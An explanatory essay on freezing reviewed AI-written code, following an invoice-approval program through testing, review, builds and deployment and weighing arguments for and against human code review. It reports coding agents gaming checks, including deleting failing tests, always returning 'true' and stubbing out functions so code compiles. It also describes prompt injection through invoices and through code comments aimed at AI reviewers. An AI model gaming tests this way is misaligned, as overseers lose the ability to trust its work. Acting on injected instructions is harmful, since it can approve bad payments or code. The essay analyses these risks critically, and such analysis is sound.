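# Freezing reviewed AI-generated code as a safeguard, and how far human review can be trusted

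## What it means to freeze reviewed AI-written code

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs. An organisation that wants to automate a task can therefore use the model on every case, or it can ask the model once for a program that does the task, have people check that program, and then run it without the model. Freezing means fixing a reviewed version of a program so that only that exact version runs until someone approves a new one. This appeals to people who worry about unpredictable AI because the model finishes its work before the program moves any money or changes any records, and the program itself is ordinary software that people can read.

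Imagine a company that pays about 2,000 supplier invoices a month. They arrive as electronic files in a fixed format, and clerks check each one. The head of accounts wants a 300-line program, written by a model, to read the invoices and approve the easy ones. An invoice is easy if the supplier is on the company's list, the invoice matches a purchase order, nobody has paid it already, and the amount is under $10,000. Everything else still goes to a clerk.

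### A live model and a fixed program

The company could skip the program and use a live model. For each invoice, the model would receive the rules and the file, and reply "approve" or "refer". A language model produces text piece by piece, picking each piece from a range of likely ones, and a setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. Even at a temperature of zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs, according to the *Glossary* in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) passes on an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company: servers handle requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the output can vary with the batch size. The same invoice, if it falls near the edge of a rule, might therefore be approved one day and referred the next.

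This inconsistency can be fixed. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When the lab used low-level code whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But even with a perfectly repeatable model, the head of accounts would have no rule to inspect and could only look at past decisions and guess the next one.

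A program puts the rule in writing. The 300 lines include a comparison between the amount and 10,000, which anyone who knows the programming language can find. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) makes the point that model-written rules for assessing company founders give the same output on every run, and that when a result looks odd, a person can open the code, change it and run it again. The output can still be wrong, since a program that confuses two suppliers will do so on every run.

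The company has to keep the program itself, not just the request for it, because the same request may produce a different program next time. *PlanCompiler* (2026) reports small but measurable variation between runs when a model wrote code freely, even at temperature zero.

### From request to running program

The head of accounts, who will own the program, first describes the rules in plain language, and the model generates the code, here in JavaScript. The program runs, but the owner has not read the code and doesn't know how it handles cases the description left out. For example, if the description did not mention credit notes, which suppliers send when they owe the customer money, the model either made up a rule for them or ignored them.

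Testing means running the program on inputs whose right answers people already know. The owner runs it on 500 old invoices that clerks have already decided and compares the results. If all 500 agree, the owner can reasonably expect the program to match the clerks' decisions on similar invoices. But the sample contains only invoices that suppliers sent in the past, so the program remains untested on any other kind.

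The next step is code review, which Google, describing its own practice, defines as review by someone other than the author, often before the code enters the codebase. Many teams do this in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can examine before it joins the project. On GitHub, a website where many programmers keep their code, reviewers comment on the changes line by line and see the results of automated checks in the same place, according to the site's *About pull requests*.

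When a model writes the code, it is unclear whether the person who requested it counts as "someone other than the author." GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a guide to the company's own coding agent, says that where a project requires approvals, the requester's does not count and another reviewer has to give one. So the head of accounts needs a colleague who can read JavaScript. Once that colleague approves, the owner knows that a second person looked at the 300 lines and let them pass, but not how closely the colleague looked or what they missed.

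Review also changes the code's formal status under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user. An artifact is a stored product of development, such as a source file, a package or a finished program. SLSA defines "source" as an artifact "directly authored or reviewed by persons". By this definition, the model's 300 lines become source only once somebody has reviewed them. SLSA traces a program's history back only as far as its source, so that history leaves out the model's part.

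Merging adds the approved change to the project's main copy. An author can alter the code between approval and merging, so SLSA recommends that the platform cancel approvals whenever the proposed change is modified. The merged version has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing even one character in the 300 lines changes the hash. The owner can therefore use the hash to check whether code matches the approved version, but not whether it is correct.

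A build turns source code into the finished program, here by bundling the 300 lines with the outside code they call. The owner gets a ready-to-run package many times longer than the code the colleague read. Nobody can tell at a glance whether the build machine added anything. Repeating the build elsewhere is a useful check only if the build is reproducible. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy from the same source, environment and instructions.

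The outside code consists of dependencies. Suppose the invoice program uses three packages, one to read the invoice format, one to do currency arithmetic and one to connect to the company's database. Those packages need 40 others, which are the program's transitive dependencies. If the project accepts newer versions automatically, two builds of the same 300 lines a month apart can contain different code. Pinning prevents this by naming the exact version of each package. A lockfile records those versions. npm's *package-lock.json* describes the lockfile written by npm, a package manager for JavaScript. The file lists every package in the tree with its version, its source and a hash of its contents, so that later installations produce the same tree even if newer versions have come out. Developers keep the lockfile in the repository beside the program's source code, and they have to pin versions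 before the build they want to control. The owner then knows exactly which 43 packages are in the program, but somebody would still have to read them to know what they do.

Signing attaches a statement to the finished program that others can check and that nobody can forge without the signer's secret key. A provenance attestation is useful here because it is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced the program. The owner can use it to connect the program on the server to the change that the colleague approved. A program built faithfully from bad code still gets a valid signature, and GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that attestations are "not a guarantee that an artifact is secure". It adds that generating them has no security benefit unless somebody verifies them.

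Deployment puts the program on the machine where it handles real invoices. The freeze takes effect at this point, provided the company lets that machine run only the package with the approved hash and sends every later change back through the same steps. On the first day, the owner knows which program is approving payments. But the program also reads a supplier list and a file of purchase orders, and other staff can edit both without changing the frozen code.

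### Four claims in one phrase

When the head of accounts tells an auditor that the payment program is "reviewed and frozen", they are making four claims at once: that the code does what the company wanted, that the running program was built from that code, that the third-party code in it is what the company approved, and that the program still suits present conditions. Any of these can be false while the rest are true.

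The company's intent is the hardest to pin down. The program refers invoices of $10,000 or more to a clerk, as the request specified. A supplier splits a $30,000 job into four orders, sends four invoices, each for less than $10,000, and gets paid with no clerk involved. The tests passed because none of the 500 old invoices came from a split job, and a reviewer found that the code matched the request. Someone might notice the mistake in the request during generation, testing or review, but every step after the merge preserves the code, including its mistakes. SLSA leaves code quality out of its scope for much the same reason, since it is designed to address tampering.

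Even a flawless review can't guarantee that the running program came from the reviewed code, because that depends on how the code is handled afterward. An engineer facing a backlog might edit the program directly on the server. The repository would still show the text that the colleague approved, and anyone who consulted it would draw the wrong conclusion about what was approving payments. SLSA is meant to remove this doubt about "whether the code that you run is actually the code that you scanned".

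Outside packages can introduce errors even when the 300 lines are unchanged, the build machine is uncompromised and the signature is valid. If nobody has pinned the currency package, the team's next rebuild can pull in a new release that rounds differently. "Approved" also means less for packages than for the company's own code. A colleague has read the 300 lines, but approval of the other 43 packages may mean only that somebody recognised a few of the names. A good SLSA rating for the invoice program would not cover these packages, because an artifact's level is independent of the level of its dependencies.

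All eight steps are over by the time conditions change, so none of them can show whether the program still suits present conditions. Auditors already have a rule for something very like a freeze. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of companies on US stock markets, allows a method called benchmarking, in which an auditor who has tested an automated control once may rely on it in later years without repeating the tests. PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires the auditor to verify that the control has not changed since the last test. It also requires the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations to be effective and to undergo continued testing.

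Even so, the PCAOB limits how long this reliance can last. It notes that an unchanged control may depend on files and tables outside it, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates, and it requires a new baseline after a period that varies with the circumstances. In one of its examples, the designers of a control assume that a file will hold only positive amounts, and the control stops being effective when credits begin to appear. The invoice program could fail in the same way. A supplier who has never sent a credit note might send one for $50,000, which enters the system as minus 50,000. Because that is less than 10,000, it passes the spending check and no clerk sees it.

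People who argue about programs like this one take three main positions, and some hold more than one. The first favours running fixed code over a live model. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that an analyst can read, test and correct generated code, and that any error after validation is a programming error, which somebody can find and fix. The other two positions concern who should do the validating. The second is that a person must read the code before it runs, because somebody has to understand what it does and answer for it. GitHub leans this way when it asks for a second reviewer on its agent's work. The third is that machines should check the code, using tests, analysis tools and further models. Its supporters argue that models now write code faster than people can read it. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, deploying a program once it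 has passed four automatic checks.

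## The case for running fixed code instead of a live model

People who favour fixed code over a live model argue mainly that they can check the code for mistakes before any money moves. If a payment still goes wrong, an auditor can reproduce the error by running the same program on the same invoice.

### What people can do with a program

*Metadata-Driven AI* gives a small example of how reading the code can help. A user asks which five species caused the most expensive damage in 10,000 reports of wildlife strikes from US airports. A model that receives only a description of the table writes about a dozen lines of JavaScript, and the user's own machine runs them. Canada geese come first, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes. One line counts an empty cost field as zero, and a user who thinks a blank means "not yet known" can find that line and change it.

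Testing is also more informative for fixed code. A program that handles one of the 500 old invoices correctly will keep doing so as long as the files it reads stay the same, but a live model might get the same invoice wrong on a later run. When Trooskens and colleagues repeated identical inputs, the live model's output was reproducible 95% of the time at temperature zero, while their generated programs' output was reproducible 100% of the time.

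A live model can also alter the values that pass through it. In *Virtual Machinations*, Erik Meijer describes a model that asks a weather service for the temperature in Palo Alto. The service mistakenly returns 10,000°F, and the model tells the user 100°F without mentioning the change. Meijer proposes giving the model only the names of values and having ordinary software fill in the numbers. A payment program that copies an amount from one field to another also avoids this problem, because no model handles the amount.

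Fixed code also protects against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a supplier could add a line to an invoice telling the model to approve it. Filters catch many such lines, and the one that Trooskens and colleagues tested was right on 29 of 30 inputs. A fixed program needs no filter, because there is no running model for the line to redirect. This may be the best argument for fixed code, since it holds even if the reviewer was careless. Badly written fixed code is still open to other attacks that arrive in the data, such as SQL injection, in which text from an outsider runs as a database command.

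### Compiled AI, step by step

Trooskens and colleagues, a team from the company XY.AI Labs and several universities, built and tested a system like this. They call the approach compiled AI. A user describes a task in a structured text file. The system picks a template (tested code for a common kind of job, such as processing a batch of records) and adds ready-made modules for things like database access. The model writes only the business logic, a function of 20 to 50 lines that fits inside the template. The tested parts handle the database, so the model has little chance to refer to a table that doesn't exist.

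*DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an article on the software-engineering site martinfowler.com, similarly recommends restricting models to small languages that can express only the concepts of one field. A model has fewer ways to go wrong in such a language, and a reviewer can read the code as a description of what it will do.

The function then goes through four automatic checks:

1. Security: scanning tools search for dangerous patterns, such as openings for SQL injection or passwords left in the code.
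2. Syntax: other tools confirm that the code is well formed and that it uses each kind of data consistently.
3. Execution: the system runs the code on test inputs in a sealed-off environment.
4. Accuracy: the system compares the outputs with known right answers.

If the function fails a check, the system sends the error back to the model and asks for new code.

People write the task description, and someone has to supply the right answers for the accuracy check, but nobody reads or approves the code at any of these stages. Human review comes only later, when the running program flags a value it was written to treat as suspect. In the paper's worked example, the program decides whether an insurer should pay for a GLP-1 drug, a treatment for diabetes and obesity. A model extracts facts from the patient's chart. Fixed code then approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body-mass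 index of at least 30 and has already tried other treatment without success. If the blood-sugar reading falls outside the range from 3 to 20, the program flags the case for human review.

In that example, the task description requires a check that the body-mass index lies between 10 and 100, but the main program checks only the blood-sugar reading. The missing check may be in the separate step that extracts the facts. If it isn't, a misplaced decimal point could turn an index of 24.5 into 245, which counts as "at least 30". Anyone can find this gap by comparing two short listings, which is an advantage of readable code and a reason to have someone review it.

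### What the tests found

The first test used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Each task gives a request in plain English, and the system has to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. Compiled AI completed 384 of them, or 96%. The other 16 failed the accuracy check, so the system never deployed them. Every program it deployed ran correctly, but this is less impressive because it deployed only programs whose answers had already matched the known ones. All 16 faulty programs had passed the syntax and execution checks, so without the accuracy check they would have gone into service and produced wrong values with no error message.

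The second test was closer to the work of an accounts department. It used 5,680 invoices from the DocILE collection, with hundreds of layouts and many errors from the software that converted the page images to text. Trooskens and colleagues compared fixed text-matching rules, a live model, and a mixed design they call Code Factory. "Key fields" are items such as the invoice number, date and total.

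| Approach | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice | Live model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms | None |
| Code Factory | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2,695 ms (median) | Yes, to extract fields |
| Live model | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6,339 ms | Yes |

The 80.0% therefore comes from a design that still runs a model on every invoice. In Code Factory, fixed code sets the order of the steps, when the model is called and what form its answer must take. Without a model, the rules found only 9.2% of currency amounts and 10.1% of customer names, and they would have given the same wrong answers on a second run. About a tenth of the mixed design's runs were slow outliers that needed retries, which pushed its average time above ten seconds.

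*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) proposes a similar compromise, in which code fixes the workflow and the model works only within set steps. This gives up part of the protection against prompt injection. A hidden instruction in an invoice can't make the program skip a step, but it might change the amount the model reports. Trooskens and colleagues concede that checking an answer's form won't catch a well-formed answer that is false.

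They recommend fully fixed code where every step has a clear-cut answer, the mixed design where some steps require interpretation, and a live model where nobody can lay out the steps in advance. *Metadata-Driven AI* draws a similar boundary, excluding jobs such as summarising free text or judging the tone of a message. The invoice program in the running example suits fixed code because its invoices arrive as electronic files in a fixed format, but it would not if suppliers started sending scans.

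The paper also reports 87.5% accuracy for its static code safety analysis, which means scanning code for dangerous patterns without running it. The researchers gave the scanner 20 unsafe samples and 20 safe ones. It caught 15 of the unsafe samples and raised no false alarms, so it was right on 35 of 40. But it missed a quarter of the unsafe samples, which matters more than overall accuracy to somebody about to deploy a payment program. With only 20 unsafe samples, the scanner's true catch rate could plausibly be from about half to nine-tenths.

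Another measurement counts against the claim that people can easily read this code. The generated functions had an average cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate routes through a piece of code) of 23.8, compared with 8 for human code, so a reviewer would have about three times as many routes to follow.

### What a run costs

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. In the function-calling test, generating a program took 9,600 tokens once, while a live model used 552 tokens per task. Generating the program therefore costs about as much as 17 live runs.

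After that, the program uses no more tokens. Over 1,000 runs, the live model uses 552,000 tokens, while the program's total stays at 9,600. Trooskens and colleagues report this ratio of 57.5 as a 57-fold saving. Dividing 1,000 by the rounded figure of 17 runs gives about 59 instead because of the rounding.

The saving depends almost entirely on how often the program runs. At 100 runs the saving is less than sixfold, and at ten runs the program has used more tokens than the live model would have. Each regeneration adds about 9,600 tokens. The calculation doesn't apply to Code Factory, which still calls a model for every invoice.

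The paper estimates that a million transactions a month would cost $22,000 with a live model and $555 with compiled AI, using the prices of Claude Opus 4.5, the model in its tests. Each total includes $500 for servers but not the cost of human code review.

That omission matters a lot to a small user. At these prices a live call costs about two cents, so the company's 2,000 invoices would cost about $43 a month. Real invoices need longer prompts than the test tasks did, but even at ten times the price the bill would be about $430, which a few hours of a programmer's time could also cost. The head of accounts therefore has little reason to choose fixed code to save on tokens. If the company does choose it, the reason should be that its behaviour is easier to predict. A firm with a million transactions a month, however, could save enough on tokens to pay for a great deal of review.

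### How aviation treats generated code

Aircraft makers had to decide how far to trust machine-written code long before language models existed. They use code generators, programs that turn an engineer's design into software. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and a companion, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to make it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, accepts both standards in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets its rules.

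The standards treat a code generator as a possible source of errors in the aircraft. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), an organisation that wants to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it must first have the tool qualified under DO-330. Qualification formally demonstrates that people can trust the tool for a particular job. According to *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, a study for the FAA by Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues (2007), it aims to provide at least as much confidence as the steps the tool replaces. The manufacturer can therefore either qualify the generator or verify its code.

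The work needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is. DO-178C grades software from level A, the most critical, down to level D. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains how these grades combine with three criteria for tools to determine which of five qualification levels applies. A code generator needs the strictest level for level A software and the fourth for level D. A tool that only checks code usually needs the fifth and lightest, since it can miss an error but can't introduce one.

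Kornecki and colleagues found that few manufacturers had taken the first route, and that only a short list of development tools had been qualified. Under the previous version of the standard, a generator had to meet the same objectives as the flight software it produced. A language model would be even harder to qualify. DO-330 calls for a document that specifies what the tool should do, but nobody can specify in full what code a language model will write. The standard also requires controls that keep engineers on the qualified version, and companies replace their language models often. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs mathematically, notes that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need qualifying again.

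The remaining option is to verify the output. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) applies this to model-written code, which engineers would have to analyse against the coding standards that DO-178C requires a project to define. The FAA is wary even of conventional code generators. Its *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its own engineers, notes that changing the generator, or just its settings, may change the code, and that someone should analyse the effect.

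The aviation rule supports the central idea of freezing, which is that an unpredictable tool can write the code if people establish what the code does before anyone depends on it. But verification under DO-178C includes reviewing the source code, testing it against written requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, which is much more than a colleague's approval on a pull request.

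The rule applies to automatic checks too. The committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools, which Pothon says may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, but it wanted evidence that they were at least as dependable as the manual work. By that standard, the scanner that missed five of 20 unsafe samples could not replace a human check until somebody had shown it was at least as good, though human reviewers miss flaws too. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a study for NASA, considered having a complicated tool write out a proof of its result, which a separate program would check. The manufacturer might then have to qualify only the checker.

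### When the program repeats a mistake

Fixed code gives the same answer every time, including when the answer is wrong. Suppose the invoice program looks for duplicates by comparing invoice numbers exactly. A supplier sends invoice INV-1042, gets paid, and later sends a reminder with the number typed as INV1042. The program treats the reminder as a new invoice and pays again, as it will for every supplier whose reminders drop the hyphen. A clerk would probably notice, and a live model might notice most of the time. A dishonest supplier who discovered the gap could also use it every month, knowing the program would behave the same way each time.

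A fixed program can flag an odd value only if someone has written a check that catches it. Meijer's model was wrong to hide the reading of 10,000°F, but the reading was absurd, and a fixed program without an upper limit would have passed it along. People can't think of every limit in advance. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* calls a specification "at best a starting hypothesis", because developers discover many constraints and unusual cases only as they build.

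Sometimes an unforeseen case stops the program. *PlanCompiler* accepts this for its generated programs, which have no model to repair them: "If execution fails, it fails." A crash is at least visible. In the wildlife example, renaming a column that the program needs would stop it before it gave a wrong answer. But if the airports began to report costs in thousands of dollars, the program would run normally and print totals that were far too small. Changes in its environment after approval are a problem for any frozen program, but a case like the missing hyphen can be present on the first day.

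Defenders of fixed code reply that people can find a repeatable error and fix it once. When somebody notices the double payment, a programmer can reproduce it at will, trace it to the line that compares invoice numbers, make that line ignore hyphens and add the case to the tests. The company can also run the old and new versions on all its past invoices and list those where the results differ, which shows whom it overpaid and by how much. A live model has no such line to correct. Rewording its instructions might fix this mistake but cause another, and rerunning it on the old invoices might not reproduce its original decisions.

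This is a good reply where errors are small, recur often and can be reversed, as most duplicate payments can. But somebody has to notice the first error, and the program won't flag it, so the company still needs people to compare payments with supplier statements or check a sample of approvals. The reply is much weaker where a single error can do lasting harm, such as a wrong dose given to a patient.

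The repair also produces a new program, which nobody has yet approved. For aircraft software, the FAA calls for an analysis of each change to identify what the manufacturer must verify again. Changing one line by hand may leave little to recheck. If the company instead asks the model for a corrected version, the model may rewrite lines that had nothing to do with the hyphen, and the reviewer must check those too.

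## Whether a person must read the code: the two positions

When a model rewrites part of the invoice program to handle the missing hyphen, the company needs a new approval before it freezes the program again. Security advisers generally want that approval to come from a person who has read the code. Others argue that this reading adds little once models write the code, and some teams have stopped requiring it.

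### The case for a human reader

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, tells organisations to give every AI-generated change a human owner, who is responsible for its correctness, security and upkeep. A developer must approve the change before it joins the project, and approval means the developer has reviewed and understood it. Another model's approval cannot replace the developer's. The main reason is accountability: "AI tools do not accept responsibility for the code they generate." Under this rule, the head of accounts, who can't read JavaScript, could not approve the invoice program. The colleague who can read JavaScript would have to approve it, and would then be accountable for any security failure in the program.

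Accountability doesn't by itself require anyone to read code. The company could announce that the head of accounts answers for the program, whether or not they have read it, and discipline them if it overpays. But an owner who has never understood the program can't explain to an auditor why it paid a particular invoice, and has no basis for refusing a bad version before it is used. OWASP's rule ties responsibility to understanding, so it requires more than naming a responsible person.

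Another argument is that a person may have information about the program's purpose that the model lacks. OWASP warns that coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands by themselves, often change files that nobody asked them to touch. Reviewers who have the original request in mind tend to miss those edits. Agents also get tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail, or by writing tests that treat the faulty behaviour as correct. OWASP therefore says that tests from the agent that wrote the code provide no independent assurance. Suppose the model fixes the hyphen problem by comparing only the digits in invoice numbers, and writes a test to match. The test passes, but one supplier bills part-deliveries as 1042A and 1042B, and the program now rejects the second as a duplicate. Somebody who knows that supplier and can read the code would have a good chance of noticing.

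Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted in August 2026 on how to handle AI-written contributions. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) offered eight proposals, ranging from a ban to permission with conditions. Debian (2026) counted 425 votes. The ban needed three supporters for every opponent, but 144 voters supported it and 257 opposed it. The winning proposal, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat its closest rival by 203 to 148. It neither endorses nor prohibits the tools, but contributors must understand, review and test what a model produces before they submit it, and they remain responsible for it. The project encourages them to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it.

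Debian has settled who is responsible for a contribution and expects that person to have read it, but the winning text does not mention a second reader. The contributor who prompted the model may therefore be the only person who ever looks at the code, which GitHub's approval rule for its own agent would not allow.

Reading code also spreads knowledge of it. Supporters of the Debian ban argued that newcomers who depend on models don't learn how the project's packages work, and so can't take over when experienced members burn out. The Zig programming language project bans AI-written contributions for a similar reason. Willison (2026) quotes Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, who says that the main goal of reviewing a newcomer's work is to develop a contributor whom the project can trust later. By that standard, even a perfect AI-written change wastes the reviewer's time. The invoice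 company has the same problem on a smaller scale, because if nobody there has read the 300 lines, nobody will know where to look when they fail.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also want people to oversee AI, but they doubt that present arrangements let people do it well. The paper covers AI agents in general, including those that act while they run. They argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve a long series of mostly good outputs stop looking closely, and people who no longer do the work themselves lose the knowledge that would help them spot a bad output. Their evidence includes research on experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

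Their remedies mostly change the reviewer's job. An employer can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, have reviewers record their own assessment before seeing the model's, and have them regularly do the task without AI. Mitchell and colleagues would also not let anyone who benefits from an approval give it. The head of accounts wants the program running, which is a reason to give the job to the colleague.

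They also claim that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, which seems to count against checking a finished program. But part of their reasoning is that a live agent can take more paths than anyone could list or test in advance. The invoice program is frozen at 300 lines, so the colleague can take a week to review it, which is time that somebody supervising a live agent doesn't have.

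### The case against, goal by goal

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can now serve every purpose of human review faster and more cheaply. The paper presents no new experiment and bases its argument on earlier studies, starting with the goals that research at Microsoft identified for code review.

The most obvious goal of review is to find defects. Monperrus cites work at Microsoft suggesting that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and seldom catch deep logic errors. An agent can trace data through the program, consult all the tests and the history of each function, and review the last change of the day as carefully as the first. Automatic tools have enforced formatting for years, and agents can extend this to other matters of style, like consistent naming. Monperrus accepts that models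 introduce security vulnerabilities at a significant rate, but argues that they can also search for known kinds of vulnerability more systematically than a busy developer would.

Sharing knowledge is a harder case. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and summaries whenever a change is merged, but admits that teams would lose some of the informal conversation that people learn from. Pair programming and mentoring would have to make up for that loss. Monperrus gives no separate argument for the remaining goal, the team's awareness of how its code is changing. This goal may be the hardest to automate, because summaries only help people who read them.

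Monperrus is especially critical of the compromise in which agents write the code and people must review all of it. Reviewers approve such code because it looks right and the tests pass, so the company appears to have a check but gets little real scrutiny. Because agents write code faster than people can read it, the queue grows and the reviews get worse. By Monperrus's account, review already took 10 to 15% of developers' hours at large organisations and often held up a change for more than a day.

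Some of Monperrus's evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The best agents solve more than 80% of them, but the benchmark measures how well an agent fixes reported faults, while a reviewer has to find unreported ones. Monperrus also calls agent reviews "deterministic", although a live model's answers can vary from run to run.

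Monperrus also acknowledges that someone who submits code can hide instructions in it, for example in a comment, that persuade a reviewing agent to approve it, and that no defence fully solves this. The problem matters particularly for freezing because fixed code keeps prompt injection out of the running program, but using an AI reviewer brings the risk back during approval. Models may also miss the same mistakes they tend to make. Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree, and using specialised models for security.

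Monperrus's proposal is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new design decisions, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. People would also step in when an agent reports that it is unsure, or when correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen. A program that pays suppliers without a clerk could meet several of these conditions. Monperrus and OWASP might therefore both send the first version of the invoice program to a human reader, and disagree only about later routine changes, such as an update to the currency package.

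### Teams that stopped requiring review

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out two rules for its AI team: people must not write code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true", and it could rewrite any test stored beside the code. The team now writes "scenarios" that describe what a user should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase. A model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team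 built working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs.

The invoice company could use part of this approach. It could write a scenario in which a supplier sends a reminder without the hyphen, hide it from the model that writes the program, and run the program against an imitation of the bank's payment system. But a satisfaction score suits some products better than others. If the scenarios resembled real invoices, a score of 98% would mean that the program mishandled about 40 of 2,000 invoices each month. Somebody also has to think of the scenarios, and a company that overlooked credit notes when it wrote the request may overlook them here too.

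Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, describes visiting the team in October 2025. He was impressed by the imitation services, which coding agents had built largely from public documentation. He was surprised that the product was software that manages who may use which systems, because he thought security software was the last thing anyone would build from unreviewed AI code. McCarthy's benchmark of at least $1,000 a day in model costs for each engineer also troubled him, because spending about $20,000 a month would make the method much less interesting to him.

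The law is also unsettled. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the way we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. If the invoice program overpaid, there would be no reviewer to ask why they approved the code, so the company would have to defend its choice of scenarios instead.

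One team at OpenAI made human review optional. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal product whose code came entirely from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In five months a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase reached roughly a million lines. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises until they approve. Lopopolo does not say how many pull requests the engineers read, and the account covers only this team.

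Much of the engineers' effort went into what Lopopolo calls the harness, the tools and rules around the agent. Automatic checks block code that breaks the product's design, for example by calling a part of the program it shouldn't depend on. The agent can start the application, operate it through a browser and read its logs to check whether a fix works. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Now they write their standards as rules, and background agents look for violations and propose repairs.

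Lopopolo explains that few checks can block a change, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That may be true of an internal product whose users can report a broken button. The invoice program is closer to the opposite case, because clerks can do the work by hand for a few days while a new version waits, but the company may struggle to recover a wrong payment. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment, and that nobody yet knows how well such a codebase stays coherent over years. A response on martinfowler.com, also called *Harness Engineering*, suggests that a good harness should direct human attention to where it matters most, and need not eliminate it.

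### Bun: a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, so the company's invoice program could run on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. The language Rust can detect many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he gives enough detail for readers to tell which code he read and which he only tested.

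Sumner discussed the work with Claude for about three hours, then read over the guide they had produced for translating Zig patterns into Rust before the main work began. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once while he monitored their output. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions and left Claude to fix the code. At one stage, the copies were replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins so that the code would compile, and adding long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

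Before merging, he checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original, but doesn't say what share. The change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading all of them in 11 days would have meant 64 lines a minute, day and night, so much of the code must have been merged without a close human reading.

Machines checked everything. At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the change and told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Bun's existing test suite then ran 60,624 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million checks, on one Linux system. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version as they had on the Zig one. Sumner merged the Rust version after every test passed on all six platforms, with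 none skipped or deleted. The suite existed before the translation, which partly answers OWASP's objection about agents that write their own tests.

By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the Zig code performed a step inside a check that always ran. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the finished program, so the step was left out too, and a feature for web developers broke. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed this too.

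Another regression was much easier to see. The translated code set a storage limit using the number 64, where the original had used a larger number, and a comment beside it marked 64 as a placeholder. Nobody replaced it, so the maximum number of long filenames Bun could hold fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Two AI reviewers and the entire test suite missed the problem, although anyone who read the comment attentively would have had reason to ask about it.

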